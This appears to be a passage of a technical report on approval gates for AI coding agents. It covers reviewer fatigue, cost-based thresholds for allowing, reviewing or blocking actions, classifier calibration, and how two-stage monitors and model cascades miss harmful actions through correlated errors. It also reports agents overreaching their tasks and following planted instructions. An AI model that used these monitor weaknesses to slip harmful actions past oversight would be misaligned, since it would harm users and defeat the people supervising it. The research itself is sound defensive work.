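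*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates a person's current reliability from their recent right and wrong answers instead of choosing a curve in advance. People seem to vary in ways that a single curve would miss. In one set of image labels, nine annotators who had passed the attention checks still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. This method is difficult to apply to a gate because there is seldom feedback on whether an approval was right.

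### What might help

Turan's model implies a cap on how many requests each reviewer handles, but nobody seems to have measured the right number for agent actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a cap of 50 prompts would have removed the worst stretch, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. The operator also has to decide what happens to requests beyond the cap. If the gate allows them, they get no check at all instead of a poor one. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving long runs of approvals a second look. Both ideas seem sensible, but they did not test them.

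Some rules already limit how long people work without a break, to 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security, but the evidence for such short limits is weak. In one baggage study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose to take a break detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. In the mammography data, false alarms rose again after breaks, with no gain in cancers found. Letting reviewers choose when to stop therefore looks better than forcing them to. For agents, this means collecting requests in a queue that a reviewer can work through in one sitting, provided the actions can wait.

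**Planted test cases.** An operator can make targets less rare by mixing in known ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained a T depending on the group, helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays without a significant rise in false alarms. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planted file deletions might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a data leak.

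Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

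If a reviewer can check 100 actions a day and about 1% are harmful, replacing ten of them with planted harmful actions would raise the harmful share to roughly 11%. The reviewer would check ten fewer real actions, but the planted ones would also measure how well the reviewer is doing. The gate must block every planted action, even if the reviewer approves it.

Filtering out harmless requests before they reach a person saves time and makes harmful requests less rare among those that remain. In the earlier example, a dry run cut about 1,009 flags to 18, of which 7 or 8 were harmful, raising the harmful share from under 1% to about 40%. That is close to the share in Yan's study, where people who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach. The tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the difference fits the research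 on rare targets. The filter has to be accurate, though, because nobody reviews the harmful actions it removes by mistake.

A prompt that shows only the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. Clear wording is not enough on its own. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and people who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreach.

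But a clear prompt could at least direct attention to the right requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. They can only do that if they can tell that a command deletes something. For the sixty files, the prompt could label 59 as build output and one as having no backup, and list that one first.

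## Setting thresholds from the cost of each response

If reviewers approve most of what they see, a gate may do better by blocking a doubtful action than by asking someone about it, depending on the downsides of each response and how often it goes wrong. The basic method comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern recognition paper in which Chow derived the best rule for a machine that may decline to answer when it is unsure. Researchers now call declining the reject option.

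Suppose a classifier can answer yes, answer no, or decline. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining. Under Chow's rule, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes it, the classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. The penalty for declining has to be less than 0.5, because even a guess at 50–50 odds has an average penalty of only 0.5.

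The choice is much the same for a gate that can allow an action, block it or send it to a person. But letting a harmful action through is usually far worse than blocking a harmless one, and the person may also be wrong.

### The two thresholds

The calculation needs five numbers:

- *p*: the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L*: the loss if a harmful action runs.
- *B*: the loss from blocking a harmless action.
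- *c*: the cost of a review.
- *m*: the reviewer's miss rate.

Assume for now that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action, and that blocking a harmful one costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

- Allow: *pL*
- Review: *c* + *pmL*
- Block: (1 − *p*)*B*

Review is cheaper than allowing when *c* + *pmL* < *pL*, which means

*p* > *c* / ((1 − *m*)*L*).

It is cheaper than blocking when *c* + *pmL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

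*p* < (*B* − *c*) / (*mL* + *B*).

The gate should allow actions below the lower threshold, block those above the upper one, and send the rest to a human reviewer. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer is perfect, the thresholds are *c* and 1 − *c*, which is Chow's rule.

Suppose losing a colleague's unfinished work costs $10,000, doing a blocked task by hand costs $50 of a programmer's time, and a three-minute review costs $5. The table compares a careful reviewer, who misses 20% of harmful actions, with one who misses 86.4%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did when they clicked through prompts.

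| | Misses 20% | Misses 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Review pays when *p* is between | 0.06% and 2.2% | 0.37% and 0.52% |
| Most that one review can save, on average | $35 | $1.80 |

Without a reviewer, the gate should switch from allowing to blocking at *B* / (*L* + *B*), or about 0.5%. Review helps most at that point because neither allowing nor blocking is clearly better. The careful reviewer is useful over a wide range around that point, while the other reviewer is barely worth asking even there.

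In the earlier worked example, a check flagged 1,009 actions a day, of which 9 were harmful, so *p* is about 0.9% for a typical flag. The gate could treat all of them the same way:

| Response to the 1,009 flags | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|
| Allow them all | $90,000 |
| Send them to reviewers who miss 86.4% | $83,000 |
| Block them all | $50,000 |
| Send them to reviewers who miss 20% | $23,000 |

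Careful review would cost less than half as much as blocking. But if reviewers approve requests without checking them, the company would do better to block all 1,009 and accept the complaints.

The formulas also suggest a different use for the dry run, which cut those flags to about 18, including 7 or 8 harmful ones. With a 40% chance that each is harmful, the gate should block all 18. Blocking them would cost about $500 a day in lost harmless work, while even the careful reviewers would let through one or two harmful actions, at a cost of about $15,000. So human review is most useful for moderately suspicious actions, and the most suspicious ones are often better blocked.

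A review can cost more than $5 if it interrupts someone who is busy. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied similar reasoning to LookOut, an email assistant that did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar, depending on how likely the user was to want a meeting. He argued that such software should also consider whether the user is busy. If interrupting a programmer costs $20, the range in which it is worth asking the careful reviewer shrinks to between 0.25% and 1.5%, and asking the inattentive one is never worthwhile. The cost also rises when more actions need review than people can handle.

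### When the review tier disappears

Real reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions. If they do so at a false alarm rate *f*, a review costs *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*, and the thresholds become:

- Review above (*c* + *fB*) / ((1 − *m*)*L* + *fB*)
- Block above ((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*) / (*mL* + (1 − *f*)*B*)

As *f* rises, the lower threshold goes up and the upper one comes down. They meet at the point where allowing and blocking cost the same, *LB* / (*L* + *B*), or $49.75 in the example. A review tier is worth having only if

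*c* < (1 − *m* − *f*) × *LB* / (*L* + *B*).

With a $5 review, the reviewer's two error rates must add up to less than about 90%. Approving everything gives rates of 100% and 0%, refusing everything gives 0% and 100%, and tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so such a review would be worthless even if it were free.

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of harmful actions, so their review would be worthwhile only if they refused no more than about 3.5% of harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless actions at that rate, review would be worthwhile only when the probability that an action is harmful is between 0.48% and 0.50%. This is only a rough indication of how narrow that range is, because the two groups are different and users may refuse a harmless command for good reasons.

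Error rates also vary a lot with the kind of action. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players blocked a harmless command to delete build output 45% of the time, and a harmless command to use a company's internal package source 59% of the time. With the same costs and a one-third miss rate, review would be worthwhile for actions like the deletion when the chance that the action is a threat is between 0.41% and 0.67%. Review would never be worthwhile for actions like the change of package source, because the two error rates add up to 92%.

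Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands, so they were probably more suspicious than people at work. Wauters also chose these commands as examples of overblocking. But the miss rates varied just as widely, from 11.7% for obviously destructive commands to 64.7% for a routine-looking script that sent data to an outside server. An operator should therefore estimate *m* and *f* separately for each type of action, such as deletions, scripts and messages.

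Doctors have used the same calculation for decades to choose among leaving a patient untreated, ordering a test and treating at once, which correspond to allowing, reviewing and blocking. Pauker and Kassirer derived the two thresholds for an imperfect test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) uses the formulas above with the cost of the test set to zero.

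In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) found a real case in which the middle option, testing, is never the best choice. In rural Burkina Faso, malaria caused about 25% of fevers among adults and older children in the rainy season. If only deaths mattered, testing would be best when the probability of malaria was between 3% and 60.9%, a range that includes these patients. Once the researchers included money, a test was worth at most €0.64 but cost €0.71, so no probability of malaria justified testing. In the dry season, a test was worth up to €0.75, and testing was justified only between 50.6% and 54.7%.

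### Turning a score into a probability

All these thresholds are probabilities, but most gates produce scores. When Turan had a language model rate actions from 0 to 100, a score of 30 did not necessarily mean that 30% of the actions with that score were harmful. A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about one in 200 of the actions with a *p* of 0.5% turn out to be harmful. If one in 20 of them is actually harmful, the gate will send actions to the careful reviewer when it should block them.

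To calibrate a score, the operator needs a sample of past actions with a record of which were harmful. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*)))

Here *s* is the score, and the software chooses the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the curve to the sample. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a step function. It takes the share of harmful actions at each score level and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability. This method can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more data than fitting the curve.

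In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used both methods on a standard set of network attacks. They assumed a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. For one of their two detectors, switching from raw scores with a 50% threshold to calibrated scores with the 9.1% threshold cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

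It's impossible to tell how much of this came from calibration, because the study lowered the threshold at the same time. A third change, a rule that escalated any alert with a probability between 45% and 55% regardless of the threshold, had no effect because every such alert was already well above 9.1%. The analysts in the study were also simulated, and they followed the recommendation exactly.

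*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, goes further and calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data. In practice, every gate has to estimate its scores from data, so the operator should use the formulas to find a starting point, then try nearby thresholds on other labelled actions and compare the total costs.

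Harm is usually more common in test sets than in real use, so probabilities fitted to a test set will be too high. Horvitz's LookOut, for example, learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and a probability fitted to that mix will be too high for an inbox where fewer than half are relevant. The correction for a probability of harm is to convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the odds of harm in real use to the odds in the test set.

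Suppose half the actions in a test set are harmful, but only 0.01% of real actions are. An action that scores 99% on the test scale then has a real chance of harm of about 1%, and one that scores 80% has a chance of about 0.04%. With the careful reviewer, the gate should send the 99% action to a person and allow the 80% one. An operator who didn't correct for the difference in base rates would block both. The correction assumes that the harmful test cases look like real ones, which is doubtful if a language model wrote them.

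### When harmful examples are few

The lower threshold of 0.06% is about one harmful action in 1,600. Suppose the operator labels 10,000 actions with similar scores, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each, and finds six harmful ones. The best estimate of *p* is 0.06%, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.13%. The operator still would not know whether such actions belong above or below the threshold.

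Even if 1,000 labelled actions include no harmful ones, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%, roughly five times the lower threshold. A staircase fitted to these actions would set *p* to exactly zero, so the gate would allow them however large the possible loss. The S-shaped curve avoids the zero, but its value at low scores then depends mostly on the assumed shape.

As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the gate only has to determine which side of a threshold an action falls on. If the upper threshold is 2.2%, an action gets the same response whether *p* is 10% or 60%. The operator can therefore save labelling effort by concentrating on scores near the thresholds. With an inattentive reviewer, however, the range between the thresholds is only 0.37% to 0.52%, which is too narrow for any realistic amount of data to show which actions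 belong in it.

### Estimating the loss

The operator can measure the cost of a review fairly easily and can estimate the cost of a wrong block from the time people lose. The loss from a harmful action, *L*, is much harder to estimate because the worst cases are rare and differ greatly. The table shows how the thresholds change when *L* is ten times smaller or larger.

| Loss from a harmful action | Review pays, if the reviewer misses 20% | Review pays, if the reviewer misses 86.4% |
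|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.6% to 18% | 3.7% to 4.9% |
| $10,000 | 0.06% to 2.2% | 0.37% to 0.52% |
| $100,000 | 0.006% to 0.22% | 0.037% to 0.052% |

Most of the thresholds move by about a factor of ten. A flagged action with a 0.9% chance of harm should go to the careful reviewer if the loss is $1,000 or $10,000, but the gate should block it if the loss is $100,000. With the inattentive reviewer, the gate should allow the action at $1,000 and block it at $10,000, without sending it for review in either case.

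An average of past losses can be a poor estimate of *L*. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost $100 and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,000, but an operator who has recorded only 20 incidents has probably seen no loss above $100. The estimate of *L* would then be 100 times too small, and the thresholds would be far too high.

Bisoffi and colleagues had a similar problem in choosing the value of preventing a death. They used figures from €525 to €3,150, based on benchmarks for cost-effective health programmes. Moving from the lowest figure to the highest reduced the threshold for treating young children when no test was available from 5.4% to 1.1%. At the lowest figure, the standard drug was not worth its price for adults, even those who certainly had malaria. These conclusions depend heavily on the value placed on preventing a death, which many people would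 refuse to choose.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experienced people give unreliable thresholds when asked for them directly. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say they would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. In one survey of 242 health professionals in South Asia, the typical answer was 25%, but the weights they gave to the harms of the disease and the treatment implied a threshold of 2%.

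The calculation may leave out that doctors seem to mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. In a small study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants had named.

An operator can check an intuitive threshold by working backwards. Without a review tier, a gate that blocks above a threshold *t* treats the loss as

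*L* = *B*(1 − *t*) / *t*.

If an administrator wants to block only actions with at least a 20% chance of harm, and a wrong block costs $50, that threshold implies that allowing a harmful action costs $200. Most people would expect the loss of a production database to cost more than that.

Using several values of *L* instead of one also helps. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where 0 was a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 was something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. A gate could assign a loss to each level. The values would still be guesses, but an error in the loss assigned to a leak would no longer affect how the gate handles scratch files.

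Sometimes the cheapest remedy is to reduce the loss itself. If the sixty files have a backup and restoring them would take an hour, *L* might be $100. The careful reviewer is then worth asking only at probabilities between about 6% and 64%, and the inattentive one is never worth asking. A backup costs far less than teaching people to read every prompt, and it also protects against harm that reviewers miss.

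### A cost ratio on 125 agent actions

Turan tried setting a threshold from costs on the 125 deliberately difficult actions described earlier. The only choices were to allow an action or send it to a person, with these costs:

| Turan's label | Number of actions | Cost of allowing | Cost of sending to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

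The penalty for allowing an action that the gate should have blocked was 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. The gate had to send nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones. A stronger scoring model could allow only a small share of the actions without missing a dangerous one.

Turan attributes this result to the 50-to-1 ratio, but the mix of actions matters at least as much. Sending all 125 actions to a person costs 73 points, and allowing them all costs 1,810. Even at a ratio of 1 to 1, allowing them all would cost 291, still four times as much as sending them all. The comparison reverses in ordinary traffic. If one action in 10,000 should be blocked and the rest are safe, then at 50 to 1, allowing everything costs 1/200 as much as sending everything to a person. An operator who tuned a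 gate on a difficult test set would therefore send reviewers far too many actions in ordinary traffic.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge every action they receive correctly. If they missed a fifth of the dangerous actions, or most of them, sending every action for review would look much less attractive.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model played three reviewers, who agreed only moderately overall (a kappa of 0.52). The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). The majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

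The cautious reviewer considered about twice as many actions unsafe as the pragmatic one, so calibrating the score to the cautious reviewer's labels would make *p* about twice as high on average for the same actions.

Turan found that the disagreement was mostly about how much risk to tolerate. That suggests asking people to label outcomes, such as whether anyone lost a file or whether a password left the company, and using *L* and *B* to account for risk tolerance. Otherwise a labeller's caution counts twice, in both the probability and the cost. Some disputes would also come down to facts that a gate can check. In Wauters's game, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays a shell settings file, which is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords there.

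### Fixing a miss rate instead

An operator who cannot quantify harm can instead choose a tolerable miss rate and then minimise false alarms. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach. Wiefling and colleagues set their login thresholds this way, by sorting simulated attacks by score and choosing what share to stop.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that errors and declined cases are hard to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units, such as lives and hours. They compare three ways of setting up the problem: assigning a penalty to declining, fixing the average loss on the cases the machine decides, and fixing the share of cases it decides. In all three, the machine ranks cases by expected loss and declines those above a cut-off, and only the position of the cut-off differs.

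For such a rule, the score only has to rank the cases correctly, so the Neyman-Pearson approach doesn't need calibrated probabilities, a base rate or a value for *L*, the three inputs an operator is least likely to have. But it needs many harmful examples. Even if a gate catches all 52 harmful actions in a test, its true miss rate could be almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmful examples with no misses.

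Fixing a miss rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, calculated the implied ratio for a bank fraud target that fixed the false-alarm rate instead. The target was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applications. This treats wrongly rejecting an applicant as 5.7% as bad as accepting a fraud, so one accepted fraud counts as much as about 18 wrongly rejected applicants. A bank that finds this ratio unreasonable should choose a different target.

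The same check works for Anthropic's two-stage gate. In the worked example, adding the second stage avoided blocking about 8,100 harmless actions a day and let through about one more harmful action. If each wrong block costs $50, the second stage is worthwhile as long as the average harmful action costs less than about $390,000. A company can judge whether its average loss would be below that figure much more easily than it can estimate the loss itself.

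Costs are the better basis for thresholds when the operator knows roughly how often harm occurs and can put a price on it, as with cloud spending or deletions that can be restored from a backup. If an agent moves from a test server to a production one, *L* rises and the gate becomes stricter, whereas a 5% miss rate stays the same. A fixed miss rate also counts a lost scratch file and a lost database equally unless the operator sets a separate limit for each.

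The Neyman-Pearson approach is better for harms such as leaks of private messages, where people can agree that a gate should catch 99% of leaks but can't agree on how much harm each one does. It also suits planted instructions and agents that pursue their own aims, because their base rate is unknown and most of the examples are synthetic. But the operator has to check the resulting false alarm rate before adopting the target. On Turan's 125 actions, allowing no misses meant stopping nearly every safe action, which is a sign that the score is too weak for that target. If a company would not accept a particular loss at any probability, it needs a rule that refuses the action regardless of its score.

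## Asking again or asking another model before asking a person

Before calling a person, a gate can have a model take a slower second look at the action, have the agent produce the action again, or hand the step to a more trusted model. All three use computation instead of human attention, but they also make mistakes, often the same ones as the earlier check or the agent.

### A slower second look

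Anthropic described Claude Code's two-stage gate in March 2026. Fixed rules handle routine actions such as reading a file, and a classifier evaluates the rest. Its quick check outputs a single yes-or-no token and tends to block, while its slow check reasons about the same input before deciding. The instructions for the two checks differ only in the last line, so the slow check can reuse most of the quick check's computation.

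| Test set | Quick check alone | Both checks | What the slow check does to the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | Keeps about 5% of the false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | Drops about 11% of the true catches |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | Drops about 4% of the true catches |

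The last column follows from the other two. The share of overeager actions caught falls from 93.4% to 83%, a loss of about one catch in nine.

Flags from both the quick and slow checks are much stronger evidence of harm than a flag from the quick check alone, because the second flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 19. If the slow check clears a flagged action, that action is roughly as safe as an average one. In the worked example, about one in 8,100 such actions would be harmful, close to the base rate of one in 10,000.

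The miss rates are uncertain. Nine misses in 52 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 11% loss rests on only five or six actions, so the true loss could be about 5% or over 20%. (The reported 6.6% is not a whole number of 52 cases, so it may be an average over several runs.)

Error rates also depend on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same gate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. The gate missed 81% of the harmful actions overall, and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. It also flagged 31.9% of the harmless actions. The classifier flagged harmful and harmless actions about equally often, so a flag was no evidence of harm on these tasks. Ji and colleagues describe this workload as different from Anthropic's, and it is deliberately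 hard, but vague requests are also where an operator would most want a second look to help.

More reasoning about the same input cannot supply a missing fact. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7%. The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software now also checks for uncommitted work before a command that might discard it, and shows the classifier the result.

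More input is not always better, though. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. It had the fewest misses when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose a gate stops an action only if two checks both flag it. If their false alarm rates are *f*₁ and *f*₂, their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

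- False alarms: *f*₁ × *f*₂
- Misses: *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂

False-alarm rates multiply because both checks have to make the same mistake, but miss rates roughly add because either check can let a harmful action through. For Anthropic's gate, 6.6% plus 11.1%, minus a small overlap, gives the 17% miss rate. This calculation doesn't assume that the checks are independent, because the 11.1% is the slow check's miss rate on actions that the quick check flagged.

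If the gate instead stops an action when either check flags it, the miss rates multiply and the false alarm rates roughly add. The table shows both arrangements for the company in the worked example, assuming two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions and flag 1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 1,000 |
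| Stop if both flag | 8.1 | 10 |
| Stop if either flags | 9.9 | 1,990 |

A second check helps less if it shares the first one's errors, whether the operator wants fewer false alarms or more harmful actions caught. If it repeats half of the first check's false alarms, requiring both checks to flag an action leaves 500 false alarms, instead of the 10 expected if their errors were independent. If it misses 60% of the harmful actions that the first check missed, stopping an action when either check flags it catches 9.4 harmful actions on average, instead of 9.9.

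Running the slow check only on flagged actions also saves money. If the slow check cost 20 times as much as the quick check, using it on 8.5% of actions would bring the average cost per action to that of 2.7 quick checks instead of 20. However, nothing can recover what the quick check misses, so it should lean towards flagging.

### Why two models miss the same things

A second model may repeat the first model's mistake, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors overlapped considerably. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models that came from the same company or shared an architecture. They also overlapped more between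 more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

One likely reason models make the same mistakes is that companies train them on much of the same text. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

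Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences relate, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on this measure across three datasets. The "right" answer was itself a majority vote of 100 people on often ambiguous sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

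In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters.

Models can all fail on the same problem even when the average correlation between pairs of them is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. For a gate, the equivalent is a harmful action that every checking model allows.

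None of these studies tested gates, and a model that gets a chemistry fact wrong may still recognise a dangerous deletion. But given the studies' results, an operator can't safely multiply two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent. The operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same harmful examples and counting those that both miss. A checker with different evidence, such as a report of what the command did in a dry run, will probably catch more of what the first check misses than a different model reading the same transcript.

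### Having the agent try again

Resampling gives the agent itself several draws at the next action before any of them runs. If each draw is independently harmful with probability *p*, the chance that at least three of five are harmful is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Chance that one draw is harmful | Chance that a majority of five is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001%, or about 1 in 100,000 |
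| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting pushes the agent towards whatever it does most often. This removes occasional slips, such as naming the wrong folder once in a hundred attempts, but makes consistent mistakes slightly more likely. If an agent reads "unused files" as including a colleague's drafts, or has accepted an instruction planted in a document, five samples will mostly repeat the mistake.

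An operator cannot determine from an average harm rate which of these problems an agent has. An agent that causes harm in 1% of its steps might have a 1% chance of a slip at every step, in which case voting would almost eliminate the harm, or it might always act harmfully in one situation out of 100, in which case voting would change nothing. To find out, the operator can restore the context of steps where the agent proposed something harmful and sample new actions. If one in 100 new samples is harmful, the problem was a slip, but if 90 are, resampling is the wrong remedy.

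*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) similarly divided the error in models' rough numerical estimates into two parts. One part varied independently each time a model answered, so averaging removed it. The other part recurred whenever the model answered the same question, and different models shared much of it. Their average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. In three of four comparisons, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced this shared error by 4% or less, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold.

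A gate can also choose the draw that looks safest instead of the most common one. If 90% of draws are harmful, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of five is harmless, but this helps only if the check can tell the harmless draw from the harmful ones. Suppose the check passes every harmless action and misses 17% of harmful ones, independently from draw to draw. With one draw, a harmful action runs 15% of the time and the gate usually blocks. With five draws, if the gate runs one that passes, a harmful action runs 46% of the time, because each draw is another chance for a miss. A gate that resamples should therefore treat flags on several draws as a reason for suspicion, even if another draw passes.

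Agent actions are also harder to compare than exam answers. Two commands can look different and delete the same files, or differ by one character and delete different ones. So the gate has to compare what the commands would do, such as which files each would remove.

### Whether agreement means the answer is right

Most of the evidence on asking a model the same question repeatedly comes from self-consistency, a technique that samples a model several times and returns the most common answer. It often raises average accuracy, but recent work has weakened the case for treating agreement among the answers as a sign of correctness.

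Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 hard science questions from each of two small models. Voting raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the individual questions. As in the table above, when a wrong answer is the most likely one, more draws make the vote more likely to choose it. Accepting the early draws whenever they agreed, and voting with all 64 otherwise, saved computation but did not improve accuracy.

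Larger models can be more consistent without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from 53 people's runs with OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's draws agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. On the rest it was wrong about 65% of the time, so disagreement was only a weak sign of error. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when instructed to reason step by step, the figures were 28% and about 62%, a wider gap that would be more useful to a gate.

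Current agents usually reason before they act, and that makes their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two open models, keeping everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one maths test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so voting among repeated answers still helped about as much relative to the room for improvement. But when a reasoning model is wrong, asking it again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

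Weighting each answer by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi examined 280 combinations of method, model and test, and found none that reliably beat a plain vote.

A gate can use disagreement between draws as a reason to look more closely, but it should not use agreement as a reason to skip a check. Disagreement is a very good signal for slips. If the agent has a 1% chance of a harmful draw and proposes one, four new draws will all be harmless 96% of the time. But if the chance is 90%, all four will be harmful about two times in three.

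### Cascades of cheap and strong models

A model cascade sends each case to a cheap model and passes it to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. Anthropic's two-stage gate is a cascade in which a flag, rather than low confidence, triggers the second step.

A cascade needs a later model that is better on the cases it receives and a reliable signal for choosing those cases. Ding found that a cascade from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1, with agreement as the signal, did worse than using the mini model for everything. The larger model was no more accurate on those questions. Chen found that choosing perfectly among 15 models for each question would have beaten the best single model by 4 to 12 percentage points, but four automatic ways of choosing captured almost none of that gain. One of them, a model that saw each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best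 overall model every time.

A second opinion can also make a correct answer wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "regressions" separately from "rescues", in which a wrong answer becomes right. It found that another model can improve on a weaker one's answers, but did not establish that this is better than using the more accurate model alone. Anthropic's slow check clears thousands of flagged actions that are harmless, but also some that are harmful.

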